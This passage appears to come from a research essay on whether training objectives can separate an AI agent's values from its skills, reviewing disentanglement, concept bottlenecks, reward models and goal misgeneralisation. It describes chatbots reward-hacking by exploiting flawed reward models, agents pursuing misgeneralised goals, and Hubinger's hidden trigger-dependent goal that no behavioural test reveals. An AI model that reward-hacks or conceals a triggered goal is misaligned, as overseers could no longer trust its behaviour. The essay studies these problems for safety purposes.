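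If such an encoder depended on style somewhere, raising one agent's desire from 0.5 to 0.6 might, for example, raise the output by 0.01. Because the encoder is smooth, a similar change would also affect the output for all sufficiently similar agents. Some share of the pairs contains a change like that, so the encoder would give different outputs within those pairs and could not have the best score. The output can therefore depend only on content. A further step shows that a smooth function of content that fills the whole range evenly must be invertible, so no content is lost.

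The argument works only if every style factor changes in some pairs, and those changes include small ones from any starting value. The number of content dimensions must also be known. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the content block too small in simulations, it held a mixture of only some of the content. When they made it too large, the extra dimensions encoded style, because this raises the entropy.

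They also measured how well the learned block predicted the true factors. With independent factors, the block explained 100% of the variation in content and 7% of the variation in style. When content also influenced style, it explained 99% and 80%. The increase for style may come from the link between the factors rather than from a failure to separate them. Similarly, if skill affects desire, an agent's skill partly predicts its desire. A probe that reads a value from the skill part therefore proves leakage only if it does better than the true skills would.

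Making suitable pairs was harder with pictures. In one test, the researchers rendered seven kinds of object and trained encoders on pairs of edited images. When they changed hidden factors such as position and rendered the scene again, the encoder always preserved the kind of object. When they only cropped the finished images tightly, a classifier reading the representation scored 0.14, no better than guessing among the seven kinds. Both crops of an image had the same background colour, and the encoder had learned that instead. Cropping and distorting the colours together brought the score back to 1.00. Because the pairs define what counts as content, any feature they share by accident can replace the one the designer intended.

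### Data gathered under different conditions

Filtered data sets, like pairs, can allow for dependent factors. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) starts from one general data set and several filtered ones. It defines a concept as a direction in a hidden space, so that each example has a value along that direction. A filtered data set contains examples whose value is close to some target, with a bell-shaped tolerance. One such data set might contain agents that want the coin about twice as much as average.

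If the filtered data sets are varied enough, the learner recovers the chosen concepts up to their order, scale and offset, and leaves the rest of the hidden space mixed. Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 data sets, including the general one. Five concepts would therefore take seven data sets, even if the hidden space has 1,000 dimensions, whereas adapting the iVAE proof would require eleven. The general data set can have almost any distribution, so desire and skill may be correlated in it.

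The filter is the weak point when this method is applied to values. A researcher who wants agents that value the coin may keep the ones that often reach it, but those agents also plan well. The filter then selects for both desire and skill, so the method recovers a mixture of the two.

In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variation in the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model more truthful, but there they assumed that the model already represented truthfulness as a direction. Their method for steering along it raised accuracy on the TruthfulQA test from 25.7% to 29.5%. The best earlier method they tried reached 28.8% and changed the model's other predictions less. The gain in accuracy shows that the direction was useful, but the experiment didn't test whether they had isolated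 truthfulness.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the mechanism that produces one factor and leaves the other factors' mechanisms alone. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (causal representation learning), report that the closest earlier results needed two sufficiently different interventions on each factor to recover every factor separately. Each intervention had to affect only that factor and cut it off from its usual causes. For the agent, that would mean changing its desire for coins in two sufficiently different ways without changing its desire for apples or anything else.

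Acartürk and colleagues instead recover the whole group of factors that the interventions affect. They use the score, which measures how fast the log probability density rises as each factor increases. Suppose an intervention raises the average desire for the coin from 0 to 1, with variance 1, and leaves skill alone. The score then changes by 1 for desire and by 0 for skill. In the rotated representation, it changes by 0.71 for both numbers. Training can therefore assign some numbers to the affected group and penalise any change in the score for the others.

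This works if the interventions change the scores in enough different directions to cover the group, and if every direct cause of a factor in the group is also in the group. If skill influences desire, an intervention on desire usually changes the score for skill as well, and the method can't isolate desire. Desire can influence skill without causing this problem. The method guarantees that the designated numbers hold only desire, but the remaining numbers may still mix skill with desire.

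The researchers tested the idea on videos of a simulated robot arm and deliberately broke several of the assumptions. Each environment had its own distribution of goal positions, which favoured movement of a particular joint. With a representation of 32 numbers, the designated part explained 23% of the variation in the joint angles when training rewarded only reconstruction, and 61% when the penalty was added. The full representation explained 67%. Although the environments differed in their goals, the method recovered the arm's joint angles, which are facts about its body. Giving the agents in the grid different goals would also change which squares they visit, so the same method might find their positions.

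The table compares the kinds of help. All of them assume that the factors produce the data one-to-one.

| Help | Main assumptions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each example | Factors are independent given the label, which changes more than their averages | Each factor, up to order and scale |
| Pairs that differ in a known number of factors | Factors are independent, and the shared set varies enough between pairs | Each factor, up to order and scale |
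| Pairs that share all their content | Every style factor changes in some pairs, and the size of the content is known | The content as a group, up to an invertible function |
| Data sets filtered by concept | Concepts are directions, and there are about n + 2 varied data sets for n concepts | The chosen concepts, up to order, scale and starting point |
| Two interventions on each factor | Each intervention affects one factor and cuts it off from its causes | Each factor, up to order and scale |
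| Interventions within a group | The group includes its own direct causes, and the interventions are varied enough | The affected group, up to an invertible function |

### Why a group is enough

It makes sense to separate values as a group from skills, rather than separate each value from the others. Hubinger's inspector needs all the values in one part and all the skills in another, but doesn't need the desire for apples to have its own number within the value part. Separating every value would require changing the desire for apples while holding the desire for coins fixed, which is hard when the agent mostly reveals both by choosing between them. The results for groups also hold when skills and values influence each other, at least in one direction.

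This is enough for the swap test. Suppose an encoder produces a value part and a skill part for each of two agents, a skilled coin-seeker and a clumsy apple-seeker. Combining the first agent's value part with the second agent's skill part should describe a clumsy coin-seeker. The unknown function h doesn't affect the swap because the encoder transforms both agents' values in the same way.

Reading the values is harder because the theorem doesn't determine how the value part encodes them. A value part of two numbers might hold the desire for apples and the desire for coins, their sum and difference, or a more complicated function of both. The inspector would need some agents with known values to work out the encoding. A developer who wants to change one value and keep the others needs a finer separation than any group result gives. Nobody knows how many numbers an agent's values require, and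 the simulations with blocks of the wrong size show that this matters.

### Labels on the output

Labeling every example with the agent's goal and training a network to predict the label isn't enough to separate the goal from other factors. Sevetlidis (2026) explains why in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. The network consists of an encoder h, which produces a representation, and a head c, which turns the representation into a prediction. Training uses the labels to score only the final prediction, c(h(x)). Many pairs of encoder and head make exactly the same predictions, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all such pairs a fiber. The predictions determine whether a representation has some property only if the representations in the fiber all have it or all lack it.

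Most properties we care about fail this test. Suppose one encoder outputs only an agent's goal, and a head makes predictions from it. A second encoder outputs both the goal and the agent's skill, but its head ignores the skill. The predictions are identical for every input, so no amount of labelled data can show which encoder we have. Sevetlidis tested this construction on PACS, a collection of pictures in several artistic styles. Appending the style to the representation raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the style from 94.9% to 100% without changing any of the model's predictions.

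The fiber shrinks if we restrict the network. If the head must give a different output for every different representation, for instance, the representation can't hold anything that the output doesn't reveal. Narrowing the representation also helps, but may not help much. Sevetlidis trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background showed either water or land:

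| | Ordinary training | With a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird type | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Effective number of dimensions | 35.7 | 1.9 |
| Probe's accuracy on the background | 88.7% | 82.1% |

Even with about two effective dimensions, the representation still revealed the background most of the time.

The same reasoning applies to training on pairs. An extra term in the objective can force the agent's value part to hold only the goal, but the rest of the network may still have the goal built in and act without using the value part. The value part would then pass every test of its contents without affecting what the agent does.

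### A paired data set for the apple and the coin

A data set that meets the conditions for separating content from style could consist of paired records of agents in mazes. The agents differ in their skills and in their goals, meaning how much weight they give to apples and to coins. Each record follows one agent through many mazes, since a single walk reveals little about its skills or goals. Some pairs match agents with the same skills but different goals, and others match agents with the same goals but different skills. Training makes the skill part of the representation agree within same-skill pairs and the value part agree within same-goal pairs.

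Equal-skill pairs alone would isolate the skills but not the goals. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, proved that knowing which factor changed within each pair does not guarantee that two examples that match on that factor get the same feature. They call this the reference ambiguity. Here, a high number in the value part might mean "wants coins" for skilled agents and "wants apples" for clumsy ones. Equal-skill pairs would not reveal this, because none contains both a skilled agent and a clumsy one. Moving the value part from one to the other would then reverse the goal. Same-goal pairs rule this out by forcing the number to mean the same thing at every level of skill.

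Training on both kinds of pair at once resembles a method by Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*. They build pairs of images that share everything except the effects of certain edits, and learn one part of the representation for content and one for each type of edit. They found that the objective needs two entropy terms. Raising the entropy of the content part ensures the content goes there, and raising the entropy of all the parts together keeps the others from storing copies of it. In our data set, anything that both kinds of pair hold fixed could end up in both parts. If both agents in every pair walked the same mazes, for example, the value part might hold the maze. Each agent should therefore get its own random mazes.

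Skills usually change when the goal changes. An agent retrained to want coins gets better at spotting coins and may forget how to recognise apples. If that happens in every pair, no pair holds coin-spotting fixed while the goal changes, so the pairs give no basis for putting coin-spotting in the skill part. If the two always change together, the method will treat coin-spotting as part of the goal. The resulting goal part would be separate, but it would contain both a value and a skill.

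The designer could reduce this problem by first training every agent to recognise both objects and reach either one on request, then giving the agents different goals. The designer would still need to measure the agents' skills afterwards and discard pairs that don't match.

To tell which theorem applies, a designer also needs to know whether goals influence skills or skills influence goals. Changing an agent's goal produces a good equal-skill pair only if the goal has no effect on the skills. When goals are the affected group, the intervention-based method instead allows goals to influence skills but not the reverse. If training time affected both goals and skills, it would have to count as part of the value, because the affected group must include its own causes.

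Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, without further assumptions, behaviour can't determine whether two agents have the same goal. The coin-lover and the coin-hater with the backwards planner leave identical records, so no encoder can tell them apart. The theorems' guarantee doesn't apply here because the process from factors to data isn't one-to-one. Adding the agents' internal representations to the records would help only if those representations differ.

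Labeling each agent with the reward that trained it is easy, but the label can misstate the agent's goal. An agent trained with a reward for apples may have learned to head for the top right corner. If the data set pairs it with an agent that does seek apples and labels their goals as the same, training will push the value part to give both agents the same output. An inspector could then miss the difference between the two goals when examining that output.

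A designer could get reliable labels by building agents from an explicit planner and a table of rewards, then training networks to imitate them. The goal is known because the designer chose it. None of these theorems establishes whether an encoder trained on such agents would also work on agents that developed their own goals.

Even correct labels need to be fine-grained. The theorem for content and style assumes continuous factors and pairs with small changes, so "wants apples" and "wants coins" are too coarse. But an agent that weights apples and coins 0.70 to 0.30 will make the same moves in nearly every maze as one that weights them 0.71 to 0.29. The records must therefore include mazes where the two options are almost equally attractive, or the small changes won't affect the agent's recorded moves.

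**Do the pairs cover goals that appear only in new situations?** *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) answers this precisely for one simple case, in which each condition shifts the average of the hidden factors and the shifts add up. Results then carry over to new conditions that combine the observed ones. Suppose three numbers describe how far an agent's weights on apples, coins and keys depart from a baseline, and the data include (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Results carry over to (2, −1, 0), which no agent in the data has, but not to (0, 0, 1). The data therefore give no basis for predicting how the representation would respond to an agent that wants keys.

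Goals that depend on a trigger are even harder to capture with pairs. Two models could both wait for the factors of RSA-2048, as in Hubinger's example, but plan to act differently once they see them. Their records would be identical until then, so no pair could show the difference, and even perfect training on the pairs would not ensure that the value part represents it.

### Measuring success

Researchers usually check these methods on simulated data, where they know the true factors, and report a score for how well the representation matches them. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found that each common score can mislead. One of the most popular, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each true factor with one learned number and averages the correlations.

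That score rises when the true factors are correlated, even if the representation is no better. For example, an encoder that outputs 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ is desire and z₂ is skill, mixes the two in both outputs. Its score is 0.89 if desire and skill are independent, 0.96 if their correlation is 0.6, and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. A value part that gives skill a third of the weight could therefore get a nearly perfect score.

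The score also doesn't drop when the representation leaves out factors. In one test, it stayed at 1.0 when the encoder kept only one of ten factors, because it was calculated only from the factors that had a match. A value part that captured the desire for apples but missed nine other values would still get a perfect score.

With few examples, even a random representation can score well, since some of its numbers will match the true factors by chance. Joshi and colleagues got 0.83 from a random representation with half as many numbers as there were examples. They consider the score unreliable once a representation has more than about a tenth as many numbers as there are examples. This seriously limits the paired data set, where each example is an entire trained agent. With 400 agents, a value part of 64 numbers would be too large.

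Another common score, the R² of a probe that predicts the true factors, stayed near zero in all of Joshi and colleagues' tests when the representation was noise. This score can't distinguish a mixed representation from an unmixed one, but mixing within the value part is harmless when the aim is to separate a group of factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting what a random representation of the same size would score. For the agents, it would also be useful to compare how well the value part predicts skill with how well the true goals predict it. The swap test avoids correlations because it checks what an agent does after receiving a new value part.

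## Can a bottleneck hold values and nothing else?

A training objective can also keep skills out of the value part by limiting what that part can pass on. Suppose the grid agent has a value part and a planner part, and the value part can send the planner only one yes-or-no signal per maze. That signal can specify the apple or the coin, but it can't specify a ten-step route, because four possible moves at each step allow about a million sequences. This bottleneck rules out one of the bad splits described earlier, in which the value part works out the whole route. It doesn't prevent the other, in which the planner has the coin built in as its goal and ignores the signal.

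A narrow representation can also hold unwanted information. In Sevetlidis's bird classifier, a representation with about two effective dimensions still revealed the background most of the time. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise such information directly.

### Measuring information

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. If half of all agents want the apple and half want the coin, a number that always reveals an agent's goal carries 1 bit about it. If the number indicates the wrong goal a tenth of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits.

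Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), measures only what A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. Suppose a value part Z records the agent's goal C and also which of two paths a wall blocks, which is unrelated to the goal. Then I(Z; C) is 1 bit. Leakage is measured by I(Z; X | C), where X is the network's whole input, and it is also 1 bit because Z still reveals the wall's position to someone who knows the goal.

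The information bottleneck, an idea from Naftali Tishby and colleagues in 2000, trains a representation to keep what predicts a target Y and discard the rest. One form of the objective is to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X | Y),

where β sets the price of the leftover information. The β-VAE's penalty is a bottleneck too, but its target is the image itself, so it has no reason to prefer an agent's goal to the colour of a wall.

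What Z contains depends on the choice of Y. If Y is the agent's next move, Z has to keep the goal and the positions of the walls, because the move depends on both. To get a representation of the goal alone, the designer must use the goal as Y, which requires goal labels.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, rely on labels of this kind. A typical network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts. The published experiments mostly use pictures, so they apply to values only by analogy.

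*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the two losses used to train such a network. The task loss is low when the network gets the species right. The concept loss is low when each component z_j of the representation is enough to predict its concept c_j. A user who spots a mistaken concept can overwrite z_j and let the network recompute its answer, which is a small version of the swap test.

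The concept loss requires z_j to contain c_j, but z_j can contain other information too. Suppose z₁ is 3 for agents that want the apple and −3 for agents that want the coin. The network turns z₁ into a probability of "apple" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z₁)), which gives 0.953 for an apple-seeker. Now suppose the network adds 0.2 to z₁ when a wall blocks the left-hand path and subtracts 0.2 when one blocks the right. For apple-seekers, z₁ becomes 3.2 or 2.8, and the probability becomes 0.961 or 0.943. The average concept loss rises only from 0.0486 to 0.0495, but the rest of the network can now get the wall's position from z₁. If this lowers the task loss by more than about 0.001, and the two losses have equal weight, training will favour encoding the wall's position in z₁.

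The leak also interferes with corrections. The usual method switches a concept on by setting z_j to the 95th percentile of its observed values. Here that would be 3.2, which encodes both "wants the apple" and "wall on the left". Setting the new goal this way would also give the agent false information about the maze.

### Penalising the leak

Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss that penalises I(Z_j; X | C_j), and call the result a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model. They can't compute this quantity directly, so they give each concept value a fixed target, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The encoder produces a bell curve for z_j, and the penalty is the KL divergence from that curve to one centred on the target. With both variances set to 1, the penalty is half the squared distance between the centres. In the apple example, the penalty is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, over 20 times the increase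 in the concept loss. Because z_j is drawn at random from its bell curve, a centre of 3.2 is also hard to tell from one of 2.8.

To test the method, they left some facts about each picture off the concept list. They then measured the share of uncertainty about those facts that the representation removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

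| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two data sets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. The ordinary networks could do this only through leakage, and their accuracy on the task collapsed when the penalty stopped it. The concept predictions stayed about as accurate in every data set, so the penalty did not damage the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing all leakage remains difficult for highly varied pictures,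 and suggest that it depends on the capacity of the underlying network.

Some leakage occurs without pressure from the task. In Shapes3D, the viewing angle was no use for the task, yet the ordinary model's representation removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. The penalty reduced this to zero at every strength tried. It also made corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts at once sometimes increased the error in ordinary models, whereas models with a weak or medium penalty generally responded best to corrections.

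For the agent in the grid, the same penalty could keep the wall's position out of the goal part if the designer had a correct goal label for every training example.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing all leakage because doing so reduces accuracy. A concept list C is complete if it captures everything in the input X that helps predict the task label Y, so that I(Y; X | C) is zero. Real lists are rarely complete, because labels cost money and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. A network that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales can be accurate only if information about scales gets through some other way.

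Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part that a user overwrites when correcting the concept and a residual that stays. Two conditions must hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where R stands for all the residuals. Together they hold everything useful for the task that the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** the overwritten part contributes about as much to predicting Y, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept contributes given the other concepts.

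The leak in the apple example is not benign, because the number that the user overwrites also holds the wall's position.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a loss that scores the network's answer after the true concepts have replaced all the predicted ones. One test used pictures of birds with only 22 labelled concepts. A network with 500 extra unlabelled numbers identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a network designed not to leak. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky network made better use of corrections.

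The two networks even used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the final layer. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both networks, although the leaky one had 522 inputs. Two non-leaky networks with different random seeds shared 4.45. A leaky network trained without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one.

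Critics of leakage argue that it makes corrections unreliable. Espinosa Zarlenga found that this happens in some leaky models, but that the added loss fixed the ones tested. Critics also argue that leaky models are less interpretable. The reply is that they seldom define interpretability in a measurable way, and that with an incomplete list even a non-leaky model can only partly explain its task. Some critics also worry that a network will use leaked information for shortcuts that fail under new conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate, but regards it as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer it.

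An unlisted goal can pass through the residual, which is a problem for anyone inspecting an agent's values. Suppose the labelled goals are apples and coins, but the agent also wants keys. Predicting its moves then requires information about that desire, which the residual must carry to meet the sufficiency condition. The network could still predict the agent's moves accurately, respond properly to every correction and give apples and coins sensible weights.

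### A language model with labelled concepts

Guide Labs built a language model with this kind of second channel. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that generates text by filling in masked tokens a block at a time. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

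h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, combines 33,732 labelled concepts, which range from broad topics to styles such as sarcasm. An automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. The second part, u, combines 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is the exact sum of contributions from the three parts. A token might get 2.0 from labelled concepts, 1.0 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the residual, for a total of 3.5. But the three parts also add up to the original state, so the split alone removes no information. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

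The training objective combines four losses. One trains the model to predict the text, and another trains it to detect the labelled concepts. A reconstruction loss trains u to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct labelled concepts. An independence loss penalises covariance between k and u so that they don't hold the same information. Madsen and colleagues chose this linear measure because contributions to the output add up linearly, but it misses nonlinear dependence. For example, if a number in k is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and a number in u is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

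The text-prediction loss can also push extra information into the labelled concepts, as the task loss did in the apple example. To limit this, the researchers often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones during pretraining.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of compute, using both this design and a conventional next-token design. As compute increased, the labelled and unlabelled parts overlapped less, as measured by the independence loss. The penalty for adding the concept module did not grow with compute in either design.

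The evidence from the 8-billion-parameter model is more mixed. A trend fitted to compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16, and the finished model did better, at 1.55. A second trend, which treated model size and amount of text separately, fit the smaller models more closely and predicted 0.62, so by that standard the large model separated the two parts less well than expected.

The separation also deteriorated during the main training run. The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues had seen no sign of this problem in their small test runs. They attribute it to heavier masking of the text combined with less use of the correct concept labels. A further stage of training, with an added penalty on overlap with the residual, reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55.

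Another headline measure, concept contribution, is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. It would be (2.0 + 1.0)/3.5, or about 0.86, in the example above, and it reached 0.876 in the finished model. But it counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so a model that sent everything through the unlabelled ones would get the maximum score of 1.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual in models with about 1 billion parameters. Concept contribution became 1 by construction, but the models predicted text worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the models lost almost half their advantage over chance. They still had three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one, but these did not make up for the missing residual.

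Giving a concept its own direction also did not guarantee control over it. After pretraining, the researchers tried to make the model write about a concept by adding that concept's direction to its internal state. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any strength. After the researchers trained the model to respond to such changes, the average presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, and text quality also improved slightly.

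Steerling's labels describe what a text is about and how it is written, not what the model aims at, so these results are again an analogy. But the same difficulty applies to agents. When the labelled part is incomplete, capability needs a second channel, and values can pass through that channel too. An independence loss helps only with values that someone has labelled. If the labels cover an agent's desires for apples and coins, an unrelated desire for keys can sit in the unlabelled part without increasing the loss.

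### Bottlenecks for human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate network, called the reward model, to represent what people prefer. People compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. The chatbot can engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward model, for example by writing longer answers that are no better.

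Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a bottleneck to the reward model to filter out information that is irrelevant to people's preferences. With S as the reward model's representation of the answers X, and Y as the human ranking, they aim to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y).

In practice, the training objective rewards correct predictions of the ranking and subtracts β times the KL divergence of each answer's encoding from a fixed normal distribution, as in the β-VAE. This penalty applies equally to all information, so the bottleneck keeps whatever improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty it adds.

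The researchers first tested InfoRM with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. This "gold" model ranked pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its rankings, with a quarter of them flipped in some runs. When a chatbot was trained against an ordinary reward model, that model's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. In tests with real human preference data, GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers to requests for help. It rated the InfoRM chatbot's answer better in 54.5% of cases, rated the answer from a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model better in 12.0%, and called the rest ties.

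The extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), also uses the bottleneck to detect reward hacking. In the bottleneck, answers that GPT-4 had flagged as hacked lay far from the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. The researchers measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the earlier answers vary along it. If those answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The new training objective subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward.

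Without the distance penalty, InfoRM sometimes lost to a common alternative that keeps the ordinary reward model but penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original word probabilities. On one harmlessness test with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM in 29.7% of comparisons and the alternative in 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it preferred InfoRM in 33.9% and the alternative in 27.1%. On requests for help, InfoRM won clearly with or without the distance penalty.

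### Giving the rest its own channel

InfoRM tries to discard information that is irrelevant to preferences. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead give it a channel of its own. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, meant for attributes such as length and flattery. The encoder minimises

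L_pref + λ₁KL_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃KL_n − λ₄L_adv.

L_pref is the loss for predicting human rankings from the causal part. The two KL terms put a bottleneck on each part, and L_rec penalizes errors in reconstructing the original representation from both parts. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a small network trained to predict the rankings from the non-causal part. The encoder is trained to raise this loss by removing from that part whatever the adversary can use. If the non-causal part contains no information about the rankings, the adversary can do no better than guess, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

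Steerling's independence loss catches only linear overlap. A well-trained adversary can catch other kinds, but like a probe, it may be too weak to find everything. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better chatbots in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

It is less clear that the objective identifies what is causal. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, only because longer answers tend to be more thorough. Length then helps predict their choices, so the adversary will detect it in the non-causal part and training will push the encoder to remove it from there. But the reconstruction loss still requires the encoder to keep length somewhere, and the causal part is the only other place. InfoRM has a similar problem, since its bottleneck can keep length for as long as length improves the predictions. Rankings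 alone can't show whether people care about length or about something that usually comes with it. Pairs of equally good answers of different lengths would supply the missing information. Yang and colleagues note that earlier methods could correct for length only because their designers had specified it in advance.

A reward model that kept only what people care about would still not separate goals from skills. Suppose someone compares pairs of routes to the coin and always picks the shorter open one. To predict these choices, the reward model needs information about both the person's goal, which is the coin, and where the walls are. Both predict Y, so an ideal bottleneck keeps both. Similarly, a reward model for mathematics has to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, which is a skill. The bottleneck removes what makes no difference to people's judgements, such as an irrelevant turn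 of phrase, but leaves values mixed with the knowledge needed to apply them.

The reward model is also a different network from the chatbot it trains, and even a perfectly filtered reward does not determine which goal the chatbot learns.

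## Do reinforcement-learning objectives separate goals from skills?

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and pursue it without losing any of its skills. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate this with deep networks. In one experiment they used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

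### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In new surroundings, the agent earns little of the reward it trained on but still acts competently, as if pursuing some other reward. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how likely the agent's path would be if it had a goal with how likely it would be if it followed a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that walked to the target's old position after the target was moved had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting square changed. The calculation requires a prior over possible goals, which the researchers say is generally hard to define, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

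These failures show that goals and skills can generalise differently, but not that the network represents them in different places. A network whose representations of "go right" and "jump over obstacles" were thoroughly mixed could behave the same way.

The CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates the value function, learned different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest values at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have concluded that the goal was to be at the wall.

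Misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered a fairly large region.

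An agent can also reach the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters. Another agent, which also learned from the new levels but without reward, did go after the coin.

### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goals an agent would learn. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes. They then trained some agents in a second stage with another object, and some mazes also contained a distractor. Of the resulting 298 agents, 108 never saw a distractor. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects,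 including objects with colours and shapes that had never been goals, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores, as it would for a noisily rational agent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the remaining pairs 90% of the time. The agents had never been rewarded for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

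Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, while the second goal's new feature gained much less appeal than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. In the simplest version, each feature has a worth, and an object's worth is the sum of its features' worths. Training on an object raises the worths of its features equally until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1.4 and all worths start at 0.

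| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red ring only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

After the first stage, a red ring is worth 0.70, so the second stage needs to add only 0.70 more, which it splits between red and ring. The cross keeps its worth, red becomes stronger, and ring ends up with half of what it would have gained on its own. The full method also lets the worth of some features change faster and lets training on one feature affect others. In the version fitted to the data, training on a red cross raises the worth of the cross about twice as much as the worth of red. With a black cross, the shape gains nearly seven times as much as the colour.

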